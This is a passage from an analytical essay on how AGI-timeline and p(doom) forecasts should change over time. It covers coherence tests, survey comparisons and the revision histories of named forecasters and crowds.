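The size of the expected drift depends mainly on how sure the forecaster is that the condition will be met. It can never exceed the standard deviation of the change in P(AGI), times the standard deviation of the change in the conditional probability, divided by P(AGI). Someone who is 95% sure of AGI, with standard deviations of two and five points respectively over a year, should expect a drift of at most a tenth of a point. Someone who is 40% sure, with standard deviations of 15 and 10 points, could expect a drift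 of nearly four points. Most of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AGI before 2100, so many of them could legitimately expect only a little drift in "doom given AGI this century". They could expect much more if the condition were AGI by 2035.

A conditional estimate can also stay the same while the unconditional one changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both numbers, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and ignores anything in between should put the overall risk at 4%. If progress then turns out to be rapid, her overall estimate rises to 10%, even though her estimate for each scenario is the same as before.

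### A bare "my p(doom) is 10%"

The forecaster in the laboratory example could truthfully tell one interviewer that her p(doom) is 15% and another, six months later, that it is 25%. Readers would conclude that she had become much more worried, when she had only switched from reporting her probability of doom to reporting her probability of doom given AGI.

Published p(doom) figures often lack a deadline or condition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The paper gives no deadline or condition for either number. The version of p(doom) hardly matters here, since no choice of deadline turns 99% into zero for someone who expects advanced AI at all. Large disagreements also persist when everyone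 answers the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), 22 participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group said 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. The version matters much more for changes of a few points or a factor of two, which is the size of most revisions people discuss.

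Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts include both conditional and unconditional versions of p(doom), which are easy to mix up. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, an 81% chance of transformative AI by then, and a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI by 2070. Only the 38% assumes that AGI arrives, so the 25% should be divided by 81% before comparing the two. That gives a 31% chance of takeover given transformative AI, which is about 82% of the 38% risk of catastrophe. Dividing 25 by 38 directly would wrongly put takeover's share at two-thirds. Even the 82% is approximate, because the dates and definitions differ.

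The AI Impacts surveys are the clearest dated example, since they included two versions of p(doom) in both years. Respondents received one of the extinction questions and a separate question that began "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist". For the separate question, they were asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

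| Mean answer | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, undated | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 14% | 9% |

A journalist who quoted the lower-left figure and then the upper-right one would report that researchers had become slightly more worried. One who quoted the upper-left figure and then the lower-right one would report a drop of almost half. When each version is compared with itself, along the rows, one stayed flat and the other fell by about a third.

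The question format explains the two rows better than coherent beliefs do. People seem to give extinction a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone. In principle, a constant P(doom) and a falling P(doom | HLMI) are coherent if doom requires HLMI and HLMI has become more likely, and researchers did come to expect it sooner. But if doom requires HLMI, the conditional figure can't be below the unconditional one, and it was in both years. If weaker AI could also cause extinction, the 2023 figures would be coherent only if doom were more likely without HLMI than with it, which hardly anyone believes.

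Small additions to a question's wording can also change which version of p(doom) it measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the undated AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard but added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which makes the forecast conditional on nobody holding AI back. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. The study lists the added parenthesis as one possible reason for the difference, along with the self-selected audience and more than two years of AI progress, but the data can't separate these effects. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested a similar possible reason why 44 people's answers differed from earlier estimates by people at the same organisations. Many of the earlier estimates covered only the next hundred years, and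 those forecasters may have doubted that transformative AI would arrive within that period.

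## How can one tell the passage of time from news, and news from error?

A forecaster who has kept last year's probabilities can calculate the forecast she would give today if she had learned only that AGI has not arrived. Any difference between that forecast and her actual one reflects other news, though she may have reacted to it too strongly or too weakly.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 she gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within one year, 50% within ten years and 54% within eleven. The year passes without AGI, and on 1 January 2028 she says "60% within ten years". Her new window closes at the end of 2037, so the right figure to compare it with is last year's 54%, not last year's 50%. Removing the five points for 2027 and rescaling the rest gives

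(54% − 5%) / (100% − 5%) = 51.6%

With no news she would say 52%. Her 60% therefore contains about eight points of news, although her answer has risen by ten.

For a fixed date, the calculation starts from last year's forecast for that same date. She gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, including 5% for the year that has now passed without it. With no news, she would now say (50 − 5)/95, or 47%. Her median moves to the date that splits the remaining 95% in half.

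| Question | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028, with no news | Her actual answer | Visible change | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years | 50% | 52% | 60% | up 10 points | up 8 points |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 50% | 47% | 56% | up 6 points | up 9 points |
| Median date | start of 2037 | August 2037 | mid-2035 | 1.5 years earlier | 2.1 years earlier |

The ten-year answer makes the news look bigger than it was, while the fixed-date answer and the median make it look smaller.

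The eight points show how strong she took the evidence from 2027 to be, but one year's figure can't show whether they were the right response or far too much. Her odds are 1.5 to 1, compared with 1.07 to 1 for the no-news answer, so she is treating the year's evidence as 1.4 times as probable if AGI will arrive by the end of 2037 as if it won't. She should be able to say which developments carried that much weight. Over many years, she should expect the effect of news to average zero, because the no-news answer is the average of the answers she might give after a year without AGI.

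Rounding makes this method less precise. If she rounds to the nearest five points, her 2027 answers become 5% and 55%, and the no-news answer could be anywhere between 49% and 56%. A few points of apparent news may then be due only to rounding.

A bigger problem is that most people publish a forecast for only one horizon. The three forecasters who all said "49% within ten years", with rising, constant and falling hazards, should answer the same question with 54%, 49% and 44% respectively after an empty year. If one of them says 60%, news has raised her forecast by 6, 11 or 16 points, and readers can't tell which unless she also gave an earlier forecast for another horizon.

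### Converting fixed dates into moving windows

Economists often have fixed-date forecasts when they need rolling-horizon ones. Each quarter, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for the probabilities of different growth and inflation rates in the current calendar year and the next. The time left in those years shrinks with every survey, but a central bank usually wants to know about the next four quarters.

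A simple conversion weights the two answers by how much of the next four quarters falls in each year, so a survey at the start of July would count them equally. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, instead estimate the weights from past results. For each past survey, they find the percentile of the combined forecast at which the actual outcome fell. If growth was 2%, and the combined forecast gave a 30% chance of 2% or less, the outcome fell at the 30th percentile. They choose the weights that spread the outcomes most evenly across the percentiles, because calibrated forecasts should produce an even spread. Using surveys from 1981 to 2020, they obtained calibrated four-quarter forecasts of both growth and inflation.

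AGI forecasts don't need such weights, which nobody can estimate because there are no past arrivals to learn from. Unlike growth, which is a different quantity each year, AGI has a single arrival date. Forecasts for "by 2030", "by 2040" and "within ten years" are therefore all points on one survival curve, and the analyst only has to interpolate between them.

Suppose a forecaster says 30% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040, and we want her ten-year forecast on 1 January 2028, which runs to the end of 2037. A straight line between her two answers gives 51%, and a constant hazard between them gives 53%. The two methods give similar results here, but they would differ greatly for a date well after 2040.

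### How far one forecast can move

A coherent forecast at p has at most a p/q chance of ever rising to q. This follows from a theorem about gamblers. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains that if every bet is fair, no rule for when to stop betting changes a gambler's expected fortune unless the rule depends on knowing the future.

The limits multiply when a forecast makes several swings. A rise from 20% to 40% has a probability of at most 1/2, a fall back to 20% at most 3/4, and another rise to 40% at most 1/2. A coherent forecaster at 20% should therefore put the chance of making all three moves in turn at no more than about 19%.

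Aldous derives a related rule for elections, the "serious candidates principle". If every candidate starts below a 20% chance of winning, the number who ever rise above 20% should average five (100 divided by 20). The same reasoning applies to periods in which AGI might arrive. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will arrive between 2026 and 2030. That leaves at most 20% for all other periods, so the chance that she ever becomes 80% sure of a different five-year period is at most 20/80, or one in four. If she does, the same limit applies to her later becoming 80% sure of a third. When she is first 80% sure, she should therefore give at most a 1 in 16 chance to becoming 80% sure of two other periods in turn.

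These limits hold only if we choose the starting point without hindsight. Measuring the rise from the lowest point in a long series gives us many chances to find a big rise, and so does searching through many forecasters. Out of a hundred coherent forecasters who start at 5%, as many as ten could be expected to reach 50% at some point, and we would hear about those ten. The limits also apply only to fixed dates, so an analyst has to convert "within ten years" answers to fixed dates first.

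### Do revisions predict later revisions?

Economists usually look for patterns across many revisions instead of judging a single revision. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a series of forecasts weakly efficient if earlier revisions don't help predict later revisions or the final error.

Wilkinson and Ferro describe a forecaster who would fail this test. She knows the best available estimate but dislikes changing her mind, so she always reports the midpoint between that estimate and her previous forecast. If the best estimate jumps from 40% to 60% and stays there, she says 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. Each revision is in the same direction and half as large as the last, so anyone who has seen the first can predict the rest.

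Real forecasters behave much like her. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf studied roughly 1,200 adjustments, which also suggested that forecasters avoid large, sudden changes. But those adjustments came from only four major forecasters and their consensus, so they provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent adjustments would.

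Studies in this literature often have too few events. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, had about 23 monthly forecasts for each event but only seven events. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) looks at combining forecasts of different events to make the test more powerful. It also considers revisions that tend to reverse, as we would expect if forecasters overreact and then correct themselves.

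Metaculus forecasts show a little of both patterns. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a rise in the crowd's median on one day tended to precede a fall on the next. This was clearest for questions with few predictions, where one person can move the median and others then move it back. The busiest questions seemed to show slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, so a one-point rise would predict a further rise of about 0.1 points the next day. That estimate is rough, and the momentum may not be real. A day-to-day test would also miss a response that the crowd spreads over months.

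These tests work on probabilities but not on log-odds, which many forecasters prefer for extreme probabilities. Suppose a forecast of 20% is equally likely to move to 10% or 30%. The expected change is zero in probability, but in log-odds the fall is larger than the rise (0.81 against 0.54), so a coherent forecaster would appear to drift downwards.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test whether forecasters change their minds by the right amount. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If p is today's probability and p′ tomorrow's, then E(p′) = p, and so

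E[(p′ − p)²] = E(p′²) − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The left-hand side is the expected movement, and the right-hand side is today's uncertainty minus the expected uncertainty tomorrow. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the total movement over its life should average p(1 − p), where p is the opening forecast. Foster and Stine use the same total to check whether a forecasting model is too volatile.

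Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will come up heads. She starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

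Forecasts that move too much tend to drift back towards 50% after leaving it. Those that move too little tend to keep moving away from 50%, as they would if the forecaster had been too cautious at first.

A single series of forecasts can give evidence of too much movement, but not of too little. If a coherent forecast starts at 50%, its total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.07, which is about 52 swings of twenty points each. But a coherent forecaster who expects a candidate to win unless he makes a gaffe will raise her forecast only slightly each day he avoids one. If he never makes one, her total movement is close to zero.

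Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large collections of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Sample | Movement compared with the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 20% too much |
| Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange | about 286,000 sporting events | 5% too much |
| A baseball website's formula | 11,753 games | 7% too little |

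The volunteers' excess movement is hard to explain as noise in how they reported their beliefs, because someone who believed 50% would have to be off by a typical 13 points in each report. Individuals' excess was also fairly consistent over time. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first and second halves of a year had a correlation of 0.71. The betting market came much closer to the standard, and removing very small trades reduced its excess to about 1%.

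Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer an explanation for why economists revise too little and these volunteers too much. They gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People revised too far when a signal should have moved them from 50% to less than 60%, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. They did not revise far enough when a signal should have moved them to 67% or more. The switch from revising too much to revising too little came at about 64%.

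Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and most news revealed little about it, and too little near the end. This evidence is less direct, because nobody can observe how informative each piece of market news was, and prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk. But if the pattern also holds for AGI forecasts, we should expect people to overreact to minor news about a distant date and underreact to a real breakthrough.

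### Testing dates and whole distributions

The movement test needs more information when someone forecasts a date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that unless we know how uncertain a forecaster is, we can't rule out any sequence of expected values as too volatile to be coherent. Someone whose mean date moves from 2035 to 2050 and back may have given very distant dates a small chance, so that modest news about them moved her mean a long way. A forecaster who publishes a date without a range therefore can't fail this test.

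If she does state her uncertainty, the expected squared movement of her mean date should equal the expected fall in its variance. For the forecaster with a 10% yearly hazard, the variance is about 90 (a standard deviation of 9.5 years). Over a year, her mean date has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving about nine years earlier, so the expected squared movement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81, or 9. Her expected variance also falls by 9, because AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which would cut the variance from 90 to zero, and otherwise the variance stays the same.

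Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that economists' stated uncertainty shrinks as an event approaches, as it should when the event's date is known. Because AGI has no known date, a forecaster's range for its arrival can coherently stay as wide after every year without AGI, or even widen if she is unsure of the hazard rate.

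Wilkinson and Ferro test whole distributions by comparing each forecast with the one before. For AGI, one would draw a random arrival date from this year's distribution and find its percentile in last year's. Last year's distribution should be the average of all the distributions the forecaster might hold this year. So given what the forecaster knew last year, a date drawn this way is equivalent to a random draw from last year's forecast. Over many comparisons, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and be independent of one another.

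This test can catch errors that Nordhaus's misses. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a forecaster who thinks each piece of news will be twice as large as it usually is. Her mean forecast is right on average, and its revisions don't predict one another. But her range narrows as if she had learned a lot, even though her mean has hardly moved, so dates drawn from her later forecasts bunch around the middle of her earlier ones. Their examples are all mathematical, so they don't show how well the test works on real forecasters.

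### What goes wrong without the resolved questions

All these tests require data that include the questions where the event happened. Suppose forecasters consider a hundred unrelated technologies, each with a 10% yearly hazard and a deadline five years away, and correctly give each one a 41% chance. After two years, about 19 have arrived and 81 have not. The forecasts for those 81 have dropped to 27%, but the average over all hundred is still 41%, because the other 19 are at 100%.

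An analyst who looked only at the open questions would find that every forecast had fallen in both years. She would wrongly conclude both that the forecasters had started 14 points too high and that they had been slow to correct themselves.

Missing outcomes also distort the movement test. If one of these technologies misses its deadline, the movement in its forecast adds up to only 0.034, whereas the average over all outcomes should be 0.242. A collection of only such questions would seem to show far too little movement. Missing outcomes can also make movement look too large. Many of the volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data had not recorded a final forecast after the outcome was known, so the researchers added one. Without these additions, the excess movement would have appeared to be 32% instead of 20%.

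Every AGI forecast to date was made in a world without AGI, so those are the only forecasts we can study. Comparing each forecast with last year's distribution largely solves this problem, because the no-news answer already assumes that the event did not happen during the year. In the example, all 81 open forecasts equal their no-news answers in both years, so the analyst would correctly find no news.

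Over several years, a small bias remains. Suppose the forecaster learns something in 2027 that is equally likely to raise her hazard for 2028 to 15% or lower it to 5%. If 2028 then passes without AGI, the news is more likely to have lowered her hazard than raised it (53% against 47%). In a world without AGI, we should therefore expect a coherent forecaster's past news to have pointed slightly towards later dates. The absence of AGI can't explain past news that mostly pointed towards earlier dates.

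### Crowds

A crowd's median can drift predictably even if every member is coherent. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%, 20% and 50%. Tomorrow they will see the result of an experiment, which they all agree is equally likely to succeed or fail. Only the person at 20% would change their forecast in response to the result.

| | Three forecasts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
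| Today | 10%, 20%, 50% | 20% | 26.7% |
| Tomorrow, if it succeeds | 10%, 40%, 50% | 40% | 33.3% |
| Tomorrow, if it fails | 10%, 0%, 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Average of tomorrow's results | 10%, 20%, 50% | 25% | 26.7% |

Forecasters can all expect the median forecast to rise by five points, even though none of them expects to change their own forecast on average. The mean does not have this problem here, but it would also drift if people joined or left, or if they disagreed about how likely the experiment was to succeed.

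Market prices may do better, because traders can profit from a predictable drift. But Aldous knows of no satisfactory argument that prices behave like coherent probabilities, so he treats the claim as a hypothesis to test. One of his tests uses 30 baseball games between evenly matched teams. In theory, the half-time price of a contract on the home team should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The actual prices ranged from 7 to 93, which he considers roughly consistent with the theory. However, 21 of the 30 fell between 25 and 75, where the theory predicts 15.

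### Coherent forecasters who are wrong

Suppose a coherent forecaster gives each of the hundred technologies a 10% yearly hazard, but the true figure is 3%. Her forecast for each starts at 41%, and she expects the average to stay there. An outsider who knows the true hazard expects three arrivals in the first year instead of ten. He can therefore predict that her average will fall by nearly five points, to 0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 34.4% = 36.4%.

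Each of her 97 open forecasts has dropped to exactly the figure her earlier distribution implied, so her revisions are coherent. Her mistake is in calibration, as the number of arrivals shows. We would have reason to suspect her updating if her open forecasts had instead moved steadily away from their no-news answers without evidence to justify it.

Simulations by Augenblick and Rabin show that different tests detect these two kinds of mistake. Each simulation used 100 series of forecasts, and the table gives the share of simulations in which each test detected a fault. If the forecasts had no fault, a test would still report one about 5% of the time.

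| Fault | Average change differs from zero | Revisions predict later revisions | Movement differs from the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 52% | 6% | 6% |
| Gives new evidence too little weight | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Gives new evidence too much weight | 3% | 14% | 62% |

A wrong starting probability makes forecasts drift on average but produces few other signs of error, because the forecaster updates correctly from it. In these simulations, misweighting evidence causes almost no average drift, since it exaggerates or dampens good and bad news alike. Average drift therefore suggests a wrong model more than bad updating. However, the simulations cover only one simple kind of evidence, and a forecaster who always leans towards the same answer would also drift.

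### One AGI question is one sample

A thousand people's forecasts of AGI by 2030 aren't a thousand independent tests, because the forecasters read about the same new AI systems and one outcome will settle all their forecasts. For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin allowed for correlation between forecasts of the same event when they calculated the uncertainty in their results.

Frequent revisions only help us test whether forecasts are coherent. In the test by Wilkinson and Ferro, the outcome affects only the last percentile in a series, and the others come from comparing forecasts with one another. They point out that a well-behaved series of forecasts would probably pass even if we checked it against the outcome of an unrelated event. An AGI forecaster could therefore keep passing the test for decades while being badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

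Even coherence is hard to test on one question. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. On average, about twelve resolved questions that each started at 50% would reach that threshold. A single AGI forecast that moved by two points every week would accumulate about 0.02 a year, so it would take more than 140 years to reach 3.

A forecaster's answers to other questions are more practical evidence. Excess movement seems to be a stable habit, so someone who overreacts to news about elections and wars probably also overreacts to news about AI. This is still an extrapolation, because people may update differently on a question that stays open for decades.

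## What do the recorded AI forecasts show?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are two of the few people who have published enough dated AGI forecasts for anyone to check how they revise them. Both are part of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, by which they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

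### Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2018 to 2026

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (a later guess) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (a later guess) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
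| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When a forecaster named only a year, the AI Futures Project treats the date as the middle of that year. The last row uses the shift of about 1.5 years that the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports for both forecasters.

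Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. A constant hazard would have moved it two years later, so either he got encouraging news or he had never thought arrival before 2025 likely. GPT-4 came out during those two years, which makes the first explanation plausible. Rounding may also hide some movement, since "2027" could mean any month of that year.

Over the next year his median moved about three and a half years later, to December 2030. The passage of time could explain this only if his hazard was falling steeply. Suppose he gave AGI a 24% chance of arriving in 2025, which is what a constant hazard implies for someone whose median is mid-2027. Once 2025 passes without AGI, the median has to move past mid-2027 by enough to cover half of that 24%, or 12 percentage points. For those 12 points to be spread over three and a half years, the hazard after mid-2027 would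 have to be below 8% a year, about a third of its level in 2025. If he gave 2025 a smaller chance, the later hazard would have to be even lower.

He almost certainly did not expect that. The 2027 in the scenario's title was a prediction of the single most likely year, so his hazard should have been higher in 2027 than in 2025. If he gave 2025 a 10% chance and expected a hazard of 25% a year from mid-2027, then 2025 passing without the event should have delayed his median by about four months. The other three years of the delay came from news, new arguments or error.

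Kokotajlo gave reasons at the time. In February 2025 he cited an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing about the gap between benchmark scores and real work, and said a slowdown in pretraining had probably also shaped his intuitions. In November he said progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The news of 2025 looks less discouraging in Epoch AI's comparison of the year's results with the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a benchmark of machine-learning research, seven points too optimistic about a coding benchmark, and too pessimistic about tests of computer use and cybersecurity. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion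 in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Someone who began the year with those expectations had little reason to push their AGI forecast back by three years.

Kokotajlo was comparing events with the faster timeline in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If the scenario described his most likely case, and his distribution had a long tail of late dates, he should have expected events to run somewhat behind it. In that case, the slower pace is weaker evidence for later dates than it seems.

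In the three months to April 2026, both medians moved about 1.5 years earlier, which the passage of time alone can never cause. The main evidence came from METR, which measures how long a software task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length he thought AI must reach before it could automate coding, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

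Kokotajlo's median moved about two years later between January 2025 and April 2026. A constant hazard would account for fifteen months of that shift, the length of the period. News in early 2026 that pointed to earlier dates offset much of the 2025 news that had pointed to later ones, and anyone who bet in January 2026 that the median would keep moving later would have lost.

Lifland's record looks more suspicious. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, and each move required new information or a change of mind. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in sixteen. That is weak evidence by itself, but his explanations add to it. In 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field selected for people who expected early dates. In mid-2024 he moved his own date earlier partly,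 he thinks, because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected early dates. If he could foresee that they would influence him this way, he should have either changed his forecast sooner or resisted their influence.

His next two changes, in July and November 2025, were in the opposite direction. The July change came partly from correcting errors in the group's forecasting model, which is a separate reason for a forecast to change from the passage of time or news about AI. The rule of zero expected change assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything her beliefs imply, which nobody with a complicated model has done.

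Fixed dates show more clearly how surprising these revisions were. In July 2022 Lifland gave about a 20% chance by 2036. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, which implies a chance above 50% by 2036. A coherent forecaster at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%. In 2021 he had roughly agreed with a forecast of "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, and a forecaster starting at 10% has at most a 20% chance of reaching 50%. The comparison is approximate because the target then was transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

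In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. His December 2022 median of 2027 implies a probability above 50% by 2040, and the chance of that rise was at most 60%. Even if his later probability was 80%, the chance of the rise was at most 38%. The change therefore looks much more dramatic as a move in the median from 2070 to 2027 than as a rise in probability. The 2070 median is also uncertain, because 30% by 2040 implies a median of about 2060 at a constant hazard. The parity question could resolve before an AI matches top experts, so his probability for that harder milestone may have been below 30%, which would lower these limits. However, he interpreted the two milestones as roughly the same at the time.

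An earlier deadline gives a stricter limit. A constant hazard that yields 30% by 2040 yields about 14% by mid-2027. A forecast of 14% has at most a 28% chance of ever reaching 50%. Such a rise is still not very surprising here, because we are discussing someone who came to our attention for his early dates.

### The same people nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public, which makes revisions to their forecasts easier to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, which suggests they answered carefully.

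In the first wave, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be in 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists assigned a probability to each level. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

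| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Panellists forecast AI's level in 2040 in both waves, so the expected change in a coherent panellist's expected level is zero, as it is for a mean arrival date. The nine months between the waves can't explain a rise, because they left AI slightly less time to reach the higher levels.

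The same rise would be hard to interpret if the respondents had changed. In spring 2026 the superforecasters' mean was 0.64 levels above the public's. Replacing a third of the superforecasters with members of the public would have lowered the group's mean by about 0.2 levels, as much as the experts' whole revision, even if nobody had changed their mind. The matched comparison uses the same people both times, so differences in their habits, optimism and reading of the scale largely cancel out.

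Even after matching, panellists who stay for nine months may follow AI more closely than those who leave. The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts, from 0.36 levels away to 0.17, but this may be partly because they read the experts' published answers, not because they learned anything new about AI.

Individual answers moved much more than the averages. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level. As the average rose, answers also converged somewhat on level 8, "technology of the century", which 53% of experts considered the most likely outcome, up from 38%.

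The panel still seems to have expected too little progress in the short term. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### New respondents every time

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table converts the distances they gave to calendar dates.

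| Survey | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | about 2061 |
| 2022 | 37 | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 24 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast distance to HLMI fell by eight years, from 45 to 37, but the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059, because six years had passed. At a constant hazard, six years without HLMI should have moved the date six years later. In that sense, researchers in 2022 were more optimistic than those in 2016, though much less so than the drop in distance suggests.

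Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved thirteen years earlier, which is much harder to explain away, but the group surveyed had also changed. AI Impacts had 738 respondents from two publication venues in 2022, and Grace and colleagues had 2,778 from six venues in 2023. The two groups may have had different views all along. Sarma and colleagues also warn that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

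In its account of the survey's methods, AI Impacts reports that the wider pool gave similar answers about existential risk. This makes a large difference between the venues less likely, although the answers didn't concern when HLMI will arrive. The invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 15% of the people contacted took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so full participation would probably have produced a slightly earlier date. New respondents may therefore account for some of the thirteen-year change, but are unlikely to account for most of it. ChatGPT, which was released between the two surveys, was new information for nearly everyone.

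Researchers' date for full automation of labour moved even further. The survey's journal version gives a 50% chance of it by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. This 48-year move was probably a smaller change of opinion than the thirteen-year move for HLMI, because when the yearly hazard is very low, a small revision to it moves the median by decades. If the yearly hazard for each is constant, these dates imply that the chance of full automation within ten years rose from about 5% to 7%, while the chance of HLMI within ten years rose from 17% to 25%.

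The most recent survey in this series is from 2024. AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but its blog still listed none in May 2026. The 2023 answers are therefore the latest available, and they predate reasoning models and most of the progress in AI agents.

### The Metaculus date

The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been open since August 2020, and stored copies of its page show the recent history of the crowd's forecasts.

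| Time | Median | Middle 50% of the crowd's probability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | – |

The February 2026 figure is from a copy on the Longterm Wiki. The current median, 15 April 2030, is only eleven days later than the February 2025 median, so anyone comparing just those two would think the forecast had barely moved in between.

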